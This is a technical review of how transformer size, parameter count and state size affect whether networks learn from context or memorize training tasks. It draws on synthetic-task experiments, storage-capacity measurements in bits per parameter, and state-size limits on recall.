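# How model size affects whether transformers learn from context or memorize

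## Background: learning from context, learning in the weights, and what model size means

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a trained neural network to do a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In-weights learning (IWL) is more familiar, and means that the network answers from information about its training data stored in those weights. A large language model can name the capital of France from memory (IWL) and pick up an invented labelling scheme from a handful of examples in the prompt (ICL). Researchers first saw ICL at scale in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, although OpenAI had not specifically trained it for ICL.

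Most of the detailed evidence on how a network comes to rely on context or on memorization is from small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained on artificial tasks. In these experiments, researchers know exactly how many distinct tasks the network was trained on, and they can often calculate what a perfect memorizer would answer. Model size shifts the balance between learning from context and memorizing, but experimental results differ on the direction, partly because "size" refers to several different quantities.

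### How a transformer works

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In a language model a token is a word or part of a word; in the small experiments it may be a picture, a label, a number or a coloured ball. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention compares a token's vector with those of the other tokens and brings over information from the ones that match. The feed-forward part, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the token's vector, and this running record, called the residual stream, is available to every later layer. After the last layer the network converts the final vector into a prediction. Only attention moves information between tokens, so the network can use its context only through attention.

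At each training step, the network makes predictions on a batch of sequences, and an optimizer adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, or loss. Even small experiments take many steps. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) typically used 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in total. After training, the weights stay the same whatever the input.

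### One query, two ways to label it

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) introduced an experiment that distinguishes the two routes. It uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each sequence has eight image-label pairs followed by a query image, whose label the network must predict. The labels are integers, and each character keeps the same label throughout training. In a "bursty" sequence, the query's character appears in three of the eight pairs. A second character also appears in three, so the network cannot succeed by repeating the most common label.

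Suppose the query is a character whose label is 417. With ICL, the network looks back through the sequence, finds the drawings that match, and copies the number beside them. With IWL, it has learned over many training steps that this character goes with 417, so it doesn't need the eight pairs. Both give 417, so we can't tell from a bursty training sequence which one the network used.

So Chan and colleagues tested their networks on two other kinds of sequence, and Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, adopted the same design:

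- **Reassigned labels.** The context holds two characters with four drawings each. For every new sequence the researchers label one character 0 and the other 1 at random. Knowing that a character used to be 417 is now useless, and only ICL works. Chance is 1/2, since the scoring compares only the outputs for 0 and 1.
- **No matching example.** Every character has its training label, but the query's character does not occur among the eight pairs. There is nothing to copy, and only IWL works. Chance is usually 1/1,600, because any training label could be the answer.

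For the reassigned-label test, Chan and colleagues normally used characters that were not in the training data. When they repeated the test with characters from training, accuracy was only slightly higher.

The two scores have different chance levels. An accuracy of 50% on reassigned labels is chance and means no ICL, while an accuracy of 1% without a matching example is sixteen times chance. The second test can also understate what a network has stored. Singh and colleagues trained only on bursty sequences, so a query with no match was unlike anything in training. Accuracy on such queries rose very slowly, even though the network labelled its training sequences perfectly.

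A network can use both ICL and IWL. In most of Chan and colleagues' runs, a gain on one test came with a loss on the other, but a network could do well on both when a few characters were very common in training and most were rare. Singh and colleagues add that the distinction between ICL and IWL is often unclear, because ICL can draw on stored information and what looks like recall may involve crude use of the context, such as a bias toward labels that appear in it.

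In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) simplified the experiment further by replacing the drawings with random vectors and the many labels with just two, +1 and −1. During training, a copy of the query always appears in the context. The ICL test uses new items, and the IWL test uses familiar items with no copy in the context.

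### The memorizing and generalizing predictors

Right-or-wrong tests are coarse. Researchers who generate the training data themselves can instead calculate the best possible prediction under a given assumption and measure how close the network comes to it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses two such benchmarks across several kinds of task. For each kind, the researchers draw K tasks from a wide distribution before training, and every training sequence comes from those K.

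The *memorizing predictor* is the best predictor for someone who assumes that only the K training tasks exist. The *generalizing predictor* is the best predictor for someone who assumes that tasks come from the full distribution behind them. Both weigh up the possible tasks in the light of the context. For the next item x,

M(x | context) = Σ P(task | context) × P(x | task, context), summed over the K training tasks

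G(x | context) = ∫ P(task | context) × P(x | task, context), integrated over all possible tasks

The first factor is the probability of a task given the examples so far, and the second is what that task implies about the next item.

Wurgaft and colleagues use urns in one of their settings. A task is an urn with some mixture of ball types, a sequence is a series of draws with replacement, and the network predicts the next ball. A small version could have two colours and three equally common training urns that hold 25%, 50% and 75% red balls. Someone draws red, red, red, blue.

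The memorizing predictor works out how probable those draws are under each urn:

- 25% urn: 0.25³ × 0.75 = 0.012
- 50% urn: 0.5³ × 0.5 = 0.063
- 75% urn: 0.75³ × 0.25 = 0.105

Dividing each by their total gives the urns probabilities of 6.5%, 34.8% and 58.7%. Averaging the three urns' shares of red balls, weighted by these probabilities, gives a 63% chance that the next ball is red.

The generalizing predictor has no list of urns. It treats every possible mixture as equally likely beforehand, and the calculation then collapses to a simple rule: add one to the count of each colour and divide by n + m, where n is the number of draws and m the number of colours. Here that is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%. (Wurgaft and colleagues' appendix prints the denominator without the m, but the probabilities only sum to one with it.)

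After these four draws the two answers barely differ. Other draws pull them apart:

| Draws so far | Probability of the 25%, 50% and 75% urns | Memorizing: next ball red | Generalizing: next ball red |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 red, 1 blue | 6.5%, 34.8%, 58.7% | 63% | 67% |
| 4 red | 1.0%, 16.3%, 82.7% | 70% | 83% |
| 20 red | almost all on the 75% urn | 75% | 95% |

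The memorizing predictor still uses the context. It identifies which known urn it faces from the draws, then answers from what it has stored about that urn, so its answer changes with every draw. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, call this behaviour task identification, and Wurgaft and colleagues count both predictors as ICL in a broad sense. The image-label experiment is a special case because the query alone is enough to identify the stored item. A memorizing network can therefore disregard the other pairs, and memorizing there amounts to IWL as Chan and colleagues test for it.

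Which predictor does better depends on where the urn came from. If the urn is the 75% one and the first four balls are red, the memorizing predictor's answer of 70% is closer to the truth than 83%. If the urn is new and has 95% red balls, the memorizing predictor never goes above 75%, however many balls are drawn.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes the same tradeoff for Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. Identifying a known chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating an unknown one, but the network must store all K known chains in its parameters. Each chain in the paper has ten states, so its ten-by-ten table of probabilities has 90 free numbers (each row must sum to one), and a thousand chains have 90,000. The generalizing predictor needs only a counting procedure,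 whose length doesn't depend on the number of chains, and this difference in storage is the main reason to expect model size to matter.

Raventós and colleagues used linear regression tasks, each defined by a hidden vector, usually of eight numbers. Each example pairs an input with the output that vector gives for it, plus noise. The memorizing predictor averages the K training vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. This predictor is called dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

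Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on enough tasks behave like ridge regression, even though training to reduce loss should push them toward the memorizing predictor. No predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks than the memorizing one, so a network that behaves like ridge regression has a higher training loss than it could in principle reach.

Wurgaft and colleagues measure where a network falls between the two predictors using a relative distance, which is 0 when the network's outputs match the generalizing predictor and 1 when they match the memorizing one. In the urn example, a network that answered 80% after four red balls would score about 0.26 if the distance were the plain difference between percentages. The researchers instead use statistical distances over hundreds of sequences.

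### Task diversity, the threshold and transience

*Task diversity*, K, is the number of distinct tasks, or item-label pairs, in the training data. Equal values of K can mean very different amounts to memorize, because what counts as a task varies between experiments. One of Nguyen and Reddy's tasks is a random vector with one of two labels, while one of Gibson and colleagues' is a whole table of probabilities.

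The *task-diversity threshold*, K\*, is the number of training tasks above which a trained model solves new tasks rather than only memorizing the old ones. Raventós and colleagues located it by training networks on more sequences from the same tasks, which moved them toward the memorizing predictor below K\* and toward the generalizing one above it. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the result above K\*, because their networks kept drifting slowly toward memorizing even at high task diversity. If they are right, the measured threshold depends on how long training lasts.

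*Transience* is the decline of ICL after it has emerged, while training loss keeps falling. Singh and colleagues showed it by training far longer than Chan and colleagues had.

### What "size" can mean

A statement that larger models memorize more, or less, has to specify what grew.

| Quantity | What it counts | Who varied it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | All the weights together | It changes with depth and with either width |
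| Depth | Layers in the stack | Raventós and colleagues; Singh and colleagues |
| Embedding width | Numbers in the vector that each token carries between layers | Raventós and colleagues; Singh and colleagues |
| MLP width | Hidden units in each feed-forward part | Wurgaft and colleagues |
| State size | Numbers computed from the context that are available for the next prediction | Kirsch and colleagues |

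Parameter count doesn't show which part of a model has grown. In a standard layer with embedding width d and MLP width h, attention has about 4d² weights and the MLP about 2dh. Wurgaft and colleagues kept d at 64 and set h to 32, 256 or 512, which takes a layer from roughly 20,000 weights to 82,000. Doubling the embedding width, with h kept at four times d, also multiplies the weights by four, but it doubles the width of the residual stream too, and so the space that stored and retrieved information share. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work that locates much of a model's stored information in its MLP layers. If that holds for these small networks too, widening the MLP should mostly help memorization, whereas the effect of a wider embedding is harder to predict.

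State size can grow without adding weights. At each layer, attention stores two vectors per token, a key for matching and a value to pass on. With Singh and colleagues' default of 12 layers and an embedding width of 64, these vectors hold about 26,000 numbers for a 17-token sequence, and twice as many for a sequence twice as long. Kirsch and colleagues, who trained networks to act as general-purpose learners, therefore treat state size separately from parameter count.

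The effect of size on ICL and memorization divides into three questions. How many tasks can the parameters store? How much information can a model hold from its context? When a network has the capacity for either strategy, which one does it learn, and does it keep that strategy as training continues?

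## How many tasks a model can store in its parameters

A network has to store every task it memorizes, so more parameters should let it memorize more tasks. Kirsch and colleagues tested this by training networks of many sizes on varying numbers of tasks. Their results fit the claim well for a plain MLP, but a transformer was not limited by its size in the same way.

### Tasks made from scrambled digits

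All the tasks are built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task has its own random matrix and random reordering of the ten labels. Multiplying an image's pixel values by the matrix turns the image into something like noise, and the reordering changes the label each digit gets. For example, every scrambled 3 might have the label 7 in one task, while in another the 3s look different and have the label 0. The matrix and the labels stay the same throughout a task, so a learner with enough labelled examples can still learn which images belong together. As in the urn experiments, every training sequence comes from a fixed set of K tasks.

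The MLP in this comparison has two hidden layers and no attention, and it takes one scrambled image at a time as input. It gets no labelled examples and no indication of which task the image comes from, so it can only answer correctly if it has stored what each task's images look like and how to label them. The number of tasks the MLP could fit grew linearly with its size, but it never did well on tasks outside the training set.

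The transformer saw a sequence of images from one task and predicted the label of each after seeing the labels of the earlier ones. It could fit more tasks than the linear limit allows. With enough parameters and at least 2¹³ (8,192) training tasks, the number it could fit seemed to have no limit, and it also did well on new tasks. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that it had switched from memorizing tasks to learning each one from the examples in the sequence.

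The transformer's accuracy supports this. After 99 examples of a new MNIST task, it labelled the next image correctly 74% of the time. It reached 62% on tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures that it was not trained on. A network trained from scratch on the same examples by gradient descent, with one update per example, reached 70% on MNIST and 51% on Fashion-MNIST.

### Three phases as the number of tasks grows

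To see what a transformer had learned, the researchers compared its accuracy on the first and last images of a sequence. They found three phases as K increased.

When trained on few tasks, the network *memorizes* them. It labels even the first image of a training task correctly, so later examples don't improve its accuracy. With more tasks, the network shifts to *task identification*, where accuracy rises over the sequence, but only on training tasks. With still more tasks, it reaches *general learning*, where accuracy also rises on new tasks, including those from Fashion-MNIST.

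The memorizing predictor covers both of the first two phases, so the threshold K\* is the boundary between task identification and general learning.

To examine this boundary, Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer 32 times at each of several values of K, the number of tasks, changing only the random seed. Almost every run ended up either clearly memorizing or clearly generalizing. Generalizing runs first appeared at about 6,000 tasks, and at larger values of K every run generalized. Near the boundary, two runs with the same model size and number of tasks can therefore end differently.

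### Measuring storage in bits

The MLP's linear limit agrees with older measurements. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks that read their input one step at a time. They paired random inputs with random yes-or-no labels, so that a network could do well only by storing the labels. If it gets a fraction p of N labels right, it has stored

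N × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

A network that gets all of 10,000 binary labels right has stored 10,000 bits. At 90% accuracy it has stored about 5,300 bits, and at 50%, the accuracy of guessing, it has stored none. After heavy tuning, networks whose sizes spanned several orders of magnitude stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, with an average of about 5. The classic theoretical figure for a single-layer network is 2 bits per parameter.

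For language models, the best-known figure is also 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists. A university from a list of 300 carries log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and the five facts together carry about 47. From each model's accuracy on these facts, they calculated the minimum information it must have stored. This was about 2 bits per parameter across many widths, depths and data sets, so about 24 parameters hold one person's five facts. The measure counts facts and not wording, since most of the data sets stated the same facts in many different sentences.

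Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured raw storage instead. They trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each sequence 704, and no sequence helps to predict another. If a trained model can encode a sequence in 500 bits, it must have memorized the other 204. The researchers added up the memorized bits over the whole data set and made the data set larger until the total stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not go into storage. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

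*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The range is useful for rough estimates, but one end is based on recoverable facts and the other on arbitrary tokens.

The figures also depend on training. Allen-Zhu and Li found 2 bits per parameter only when the model saw each fact 1,000 times during training, and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, storage of useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Tan, Du and Feng repeated the random-token measurement in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), training all the weights of a small pretrained model. They measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000.

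Storage also depends on where the parameters are. Tan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. Adapters with about 37,000 weights stored 3.06 bits per weight when attached to the MLP layers and 2.03 when attached to the attention layers. This supports the idea that widening the MLP mostly helps memorization. But attention can evidently store facts too, because Allen-Zhu and Li got close to 2 bits per parameter from models with no MLP layers after 1,000 exposures to each fact.

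In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found a much lower capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. They adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to two-layer transformers that had to memorize one random label per input. Because the estimates differ so much, it is safer to measure capacity for the network and task at hand than to use a constant from another experiment.

### When an item has several possible answers

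Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, show that an item takes more room when several answers are possible. They analysed a model's output layer, which turns the final vector for a context into a score for every possible next token. Suppose each context has several equally likely continuations, and the layer stores a context by strengthening its links to all of them. Contexts share the same weights, so each stored context adds a little noise when the layer looks up another one. The variance of that noise is roughly

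(number of contexts × continuations per context) / number of weights.

The layer can recall its contexts only while the noise stays below the signal, so the number of contexts it can store is proportional to the number of weights and inversely proportional to the number of continuations per context. A context with ten possible continuations takes about ten times as much capacity as a context with one.

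This derivation covers only the output layer and assumes the context vectors are given. In full transformers, including the openly released language model OLMo-2, Zucchet and colleagues found worse predictions for contexts with more continuations, even among contexts that were about equally common. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm the exact proportion. The number of continuations matters for experiments with urns and Markov chains, where several outcomes are nearly always possible.

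### Does storage have to grow in line with parameters?

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) challenge the linear relationship in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), tuning the training settings extensively and presenting each fact up to 40,000 times. The smallest embedding width at which a model could memorize every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, up to 49,920 facts. By their count, the number of parameters grows as the square of that logarithm, far more slowly than the number of facts.

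That count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a vector for every entity and relation and grows along with the facts. A short proof in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) explains why something has to grow. If a network has W parameters of c bits each, it has at most 2^(cW) different settings. If each of F questions can have any of V answers, there are V^F possible sets of facts, and a network that can store any of them needs a different setting for each. So

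W ≥ F log₂ V / c.

In the networks of Basareh and colleagues, the embedding table can supply the parameters this bound requires. Regression tasks and scrambled digits have plain numbers as inputs, so networks trained on them have no embedding table. Their layers must store all the tasks, and the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to K.

### What a set of tasks costs

If a network stores each of the eight coefficients in a linear regression task with 16 bits, one task takes 128 bits. A set of 2²⁰ tasks, about a million, takes about 134 million bits. Storing them all requires about 67 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, 37 million at 3.6 bits, and 171 million at 0.785 bits.

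The 16 bits per coefficient are an assumption. The examples in these experiments contain noise, so a network might predict almost as well with coarser coefficients, and using 4 bits each would cut the number of parameters needed to a quarter. Limited training could raise that number, because Raventós and colleagues' usual 128 million training sequences would present each of 2²⁰ tasks only about 122 times. If regression tasks behave like the biographies, the network would store closer to 1 bit per parameter and need about 134 million parameters.

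The same arithmetic shows how little a value of K means by itself:

| One task | Bits to store | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy's random vector with one of two labels | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chan and colleagues' character with one of 1,600 labels | 10.6 | 5 |
| Regression with 8 coefficients of 16 bits | 128 | 64 |
| Gibson and colleagues' Markov chain, with 90 probabilities of 16 bits | 1,440 | 720 |

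A network with a million parameters could store about 15,600 of these regression tasks but only about 1,400 of the Markov chains. The number of scrambled-digit tasks it could store is harder to estimate, because the order of the ten labels takes 22 bits but it isn't clear how much of the random matrix a network needs to store.

### The capacity argument

These measurements suggest an explanation of when a network generalizes:

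1. Memorizing the training tasks gives the lowest training loss, so training pushes the network toward memorizing.
2. The parameters can store only a finite amount of information.
3. Beyond some number of tasks, the network can't memorize them all and must generalize.
4. A larger network can store more, so it generalizes only at a larger number of tasks.

If the argument is right, K\* is roughly the network's capacity in bits divided by the bits per task, and doubling the parameters doubles K\*.

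Point 2, that storage is finite, is the most certain because the counting proof doesn't depend on experiments. Point 1 is true of the ideal memorizing predictor, but a network without enough storage capacity may not be able to match it. Among the repeated runs near 6,000 tasks, those that generalized had a lower training loss than those that memorized. A small network trained on many tasks can therefore reduce its training loss more by generalizing than by memorizing.

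This partly explains point 3, but a model that can't memorize its tasks won't necessarily learn the true rule. Morris and colleagues propose "one theory" that a model that can't store its data points individually has to share information between them, which leads it to generalize. They trained models on real text as well as random tokens, and as the data sets grew, the loss on new text began to fall only once the data exceeded the model's capacity. This timing is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't explain why the shared information should amount to the right rule. A network could instead memorize some tasks and fail on the rest, or store all of them badly.

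Networks sometimes fail when given more than they can store. The MLP that Kirsch and colleagues trained ran out of capacity and failed on the extra tasks. It never saw labelled examples, so it could not learn a new task from context. When Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on several times more random data than it could hold, it sometimes ended up storing no measurable amount.

Even a transformer that can learn the rule may take a long time to find it. In one experiment with 2¹⁶ tasks, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Runs with many tasks and small batches had neither memorized nor generalized when training stopped at 50,000 steps. Kirsch and colleagues removed the delay by using the same label order in part of every batch, which gave the network something easy to memorize. The network memorized first and then generalized. Since making memorization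 easier helped, being unable to memorize is probably not the only thing that drives a network to generalize.

Point 4 also assumes that a network with room to store every task will do so, but that depends on which solution the optimizer finds. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime, using half of all the possible problems and testing on the rest. For the prime 113, the 6,328 training answers carry about 43,000 bits, which about 55,000 parameters could hold at 0.785 bits each. Across several primes, networks with more than enough room still had runs that solved the held-out problems as soon as they had fitted the training ones. The networks had to be larger still before all ten runs memorized first. Song and Ye attribute this to how fast a network learns the memorizing solution and the general one. The result shows that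 spare capacity is not enough to make a network memorize. It doesn't give a value for K\*, because these networks learn one fixed rule in their weights and don't infer tasks from context.

The argument also leaves out the capacity a model needs to carry out a generalizing procedure. In the scrambled-digit experiments, the smaller transformers did not generalize even with large numbers of tasks. A larger model made generalization possible there, whereas point 4 implies that it would make generalization come later.

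## State size: how much a model can hold from its context

Limited storage for tasks can't fully explain why the smaller transformers failed to generalize, because a network that learns each task from its examples doesn't need to store the tasks. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that learning from context depends on a different kind of memory, which holds what a network learns about a new task while its weights stay fixed.

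*State* is the information from the context available to the network when it makes its next prediction. Earlier examples can affect that prediction only through the state. In ordinary training by gradient descent, the state is the weights, since each example changes them and later predictions depend on the result. In ICL, the state is the numbers that the network computes from its context.

### Counting state

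State is easiest to count in a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size vector, the state, from each step to the next. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used type, carries two vectors, each with one number per unit. An LSTM with 1,024 units has 2,048 state numbers, however long the input is. If its inputs also have 1,024 numbers, it has 4 × (1,024 × 2,048 + 1,024) parameters, or about 8.4 million.

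A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every layer. Up to a constant factor, its state size is

key size × number of layers × context length.

The constant accounts for both keys and values, and for the several attention heads usually in each layer. Suppose a transformer has 12 layers and an embedding width of 512, and the keys of all the heads in a layer have a combined width of 512. Its layers have about 12 × 12 × 512², or 38 million, parameters. After 100 tokens, it stores 2 × 512 × 12 × 100, or about 1.2 million, numbers.

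| Network | Parameters | State after 100 tokens | State after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with 1,024 units | 8.4 million | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Transformer with 12 layers of width 512 | 38 million | 1.2 million | 12.3 million |

The transformer has 4.5 times as many parameters as the LSTM but, after 100 tokens, 600 times as much state. Widening the LSTM to match this would take a very large number of parameters, because its state grows in proportion to its width while its parameters grow with the square of its width. To hold 1.2 million numbers, it would need about 614,000 units and, with inputs of the same size, about 3 trillion parameters.

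Counting stored numbers can overstate how much information they carry. The transformer computes all 1.2 million numbers from 100 tokens, so the numbers can't contain more information than the tokens did. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is at most about 1,560 bits. The transformer's advantage is that it doesn't have to discard any information before it's clear what the next prediction will require.

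### How much state a task needs

Some tasks need little state. In the urn experiments, the memorizing and generalizing predictors both need only the number of balls of each colour drawn so far. For a ten-state Markov chain, they need a hundred counts, one for each possible step, plus the current state. For linear regression with eight coefficients and a known noise level, they need 44 running totals: 36 for the products of inputs with each other and 8 for the products of inputs with outputs. An LSTM with 2,048 state numbers can hold any of these at any context length.

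A limited state therefore doesn't automatically push a network toward memorizing. In all three settings, both predictors can work from the same totals and differ only in how they use them. But if the state is too small to hold the totals accurately, the memorizing predictor should lose less accuracy, because it only has to distinguish between the K known tasks. Storing which of 1,024 tasks it has identified takes 10 bits, while storing eight coefficients at 16 bits each takes 128 bits.

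In the image-label experiment, a smaller state would hurt ICL but not IWL. For ICL, the network has to hold some information about the drawings and their labels until it can compare them with the query.

Learning the scrambled digits also requires a lot of state. A linear classifier, one of the simplest ways to learn such a task, has 7,850 adjustable numbers for ten classes of 784-pixel images. An in-context learner that worked the same way would have to keep that many numbers in its state.

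### State size against parameter count

Kirsch and colleagues trained several architectures on the scrambled digits to see which kind of size matters, and varied the settings that most affect state. Besides transformers and ordinary LSTMs, they describe two recurrent designs with a lot of state for their parameter count. One is an LSTM whose state is a matrix instead of a vector. The other is a square grid of small LSTMs that share weights, so a 24 × 24 grid has 576 times as much state as a single cell but needs no new recurrent weights.

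On unseen tasks, architectures with the same state size reached similar accuracy, even though their parameter counts differed widely. Parameter count predicted accuracy less well than state size did.

A separate comparison measured the gap between a transformer and an LSTM, both trained on scrambled MNIST digits. Each model then labelled the hundredth image of a new task after seeing 99 examples. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on the image collections.

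| Test tasks | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 73.7% | 25.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 18.1% |
| Ten random inputs with random labels | 100% | 58.7% |

The LSTM and the transformer probably had similar numbers of parameters. The published settings give about 3.4 million for the LSTM and 3.9 million for the transformer, if each took the scaled colour images directly as input. But the LSTM's state held 512 numbers, while the transformer's held 204,800 at 100 examples. This fits the claim that state size matters more than parameter count.

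But the networks also differed in how easy they were to train. The LSTM had 256 units because larger ones were harder to optimize. Its low scores may come partly from training, and a larger LSTM that trained well might have done much better. In the comparison across state sizes, the transformer also trained on batches of 512 tasks, while the published settings for the LSTM and the grid list 128. Larger batches shorten the long early period of training when the loss barely changes, so they could have helped the transformer regardless of its state size.

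The results on random inputs make it less likely that the LSTM failed only because its state was too small. Ten labels carry only 33 bits, and a short code for each input would be enough to tell the ten apart. The LSTM's state holds 512 numbers of 32 bits each, or 16,384 bits. It had room for the answers but still got four in ten wrong. It had trained only on scrambled digits, so it may have learned a way of storing examples that didn't carry over to random inputs.

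State is also hard to vary by itself. Widening a network normally adds parameters. A longer context increases a transformer's state with almost no extra parameters, and Kirsch and colleagues found that accuracy on the last image kept improving as sequences got longer. However, a longer sequence also contains more examples to learn from, which would help most learners.

Finally, the architectures differ in how they access what they have stored. A transformer compares the query directly with every earlier token, while a recurrent network has to compress each example before the query arrives. Some of the apparent effect of state size could come from this difference in access. The experiment is good evidence that parameter count is the wrong measure of how well a network can learn from context, but weaker evidence that state size is the only thing that matters.

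### Copying an input that does not fit

There is also a mathematical limit that holds however the model is trained. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) analyses a very simple use of context, in which the network reads a random string and then has to repeat it exactly. The analysis covers every model with a fixed-size state, including LSTMs and newer state-space models such as Mamba. A state-space model reads its input one token at a time and updates its state by a simple linear rule, which lets it process long inputs with little compute.

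The proof is a counting argument. When the signal to start copying arrives, everything the model knows about the string is in its state, so its whole output depends on the state alone. If the model has S possible states, it can produce at most S different outputs. With an alphabet of D letters there are D^L equally likely strings of length L. The model can therefore be right on at most a fraction

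S / D^L

of them. Suppose the state has 10 bits, which gives 1,024 possible states, and the strings have five letters from an alphabet of 26. There are about 11.9 million such strings, so the model copies fewer than one in 11,000 correctly.

The proof does not depend on the number of parameters, and Jelassi and colleagues allow the update from one state to the next to be arbitrarily complex. A fixed-state model with a trillion parameters would therefore face the same limit. This is the clearest separation between what a network stores in its weights and what it holds from its context.

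A transformer avoids this limit because its state grows with the input. The paper describes a two-layer transformer that copies a string by taking the last n letters it has written, finding the same letters in the input, and writing the letter that follows them. This goes wrong only if a run of n letters occurs twice in the input. For a string of L letters from an alphabet of D, the probability of such a repeat is less than L²/D^n. With 300-letter strings and an alphabet of 26, matching five letters at a time brings it below 0.8%. Longer strings require longer runs, but the width the transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the string length.

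This limit is high for a state of realistic size. The LSTM with 2,048 numbers in its state can hold 65,536 bits at 32-bit precision, enough in principle for about 4,200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. So Jelassi and colleagues also trained transformers and Mamba models, with about 160 million parameters each, to copy strings. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as the best fixed-state model.

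The largest LSTM the researchers managed to train in this experiment had about 40 million parameters. It could learn to copy shorter strings, but never learned to copy 300 letters. Three hundred letters carry 1,410 bits, which fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits, so the counting argument can't explain the failure. The researchers point out that a model may have enough state to hold its input and still not learn to store the input there.

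### Networks with equal state and unequal recall

Several studies from 2026 test how well state size predicts what a network can recall. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, extends the counting argument to recall of pairs. The input contains n pairs of a key and a value, with other tokens mixed in, and the network must give the value that goes with one of the keys. If the state has B bits, there are V possible values and the network may be wrong in a fraction ε of cases, then

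n ≤ B / [(1 − ε) log₂ V − 1].

In the same paper, Zhou tested small two-layer networks of width 64 on this task with V = 32. Zhou trained a separate network for each setting and recorded the largest number of pairs it could recall with at least 90% accuracy. A 32-token sequence fits at most ten pairs.

| Network | State in bits | Pairs recalled from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 262,144 | 10 |
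| Mamba, larger state | 262,144 | 1 |
| Gated linear attention | 65,536 | 9 |
| Linear attention | 65,536 | 3 |
| Mamba, smaller state | 65,536 | 1 |

Quadrupling Mamba's state made no difference, even though it gave Mamba exactly as much state as the transformer at this length. With 64 tokens, gated linear attention recalled four pairs, while linear attention and the smaller Mamba each recalled one with a state of the same size. Something other than the number of bits in the state must therefore affect how many pairs these networks recall.

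No network exceeded the bound, which Zhou presents as confirmation, but the experiment could hardly have contradicted it. The formula allows 18,724 pairs for a state of 65,536 bits, while a vocabulary of 32 provides only 32 possible keys. Training may also have held Mamba back. Zhou added position information, which standard Mamba doesn't have, because Mamba takes longer to learn the task without it. The results show that these small networks used their state badly, but not how much a well-trained Mamba could recall.

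Linear attention is a good example of why usable capacity can fall far below the number of bits. It stores each pair by multiplying the key vector by the value vector and adding the resulting matrix to its state:

state ← state + key × valueᵀ

To recall a value, the network multiplies the state by that value's key. If the keys have length 1, the result is the right value plus every other value, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with the key being used. The other values don't interfere if all the keys are perpendicular, but a 16-dimensional space has room for only 16 perpendicular vectors. A 16 × 16 state, which holds 256 numbers, can therefore store at most 16 key-value pairs without interference. Storing the numbers at higher precision would add bits to the state but would not raise this limit.

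*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) proves limits that depend on how a network updates and reads its state. In its linear regression task, each output depends on an earlier input, which a key identifies. The network has to estimate the hidden coefficients and find the right input among R candidates. The paper measures regret, the total extra squared error compared with the best possible predictor. If regret grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, the network keeps making avoidable errors.

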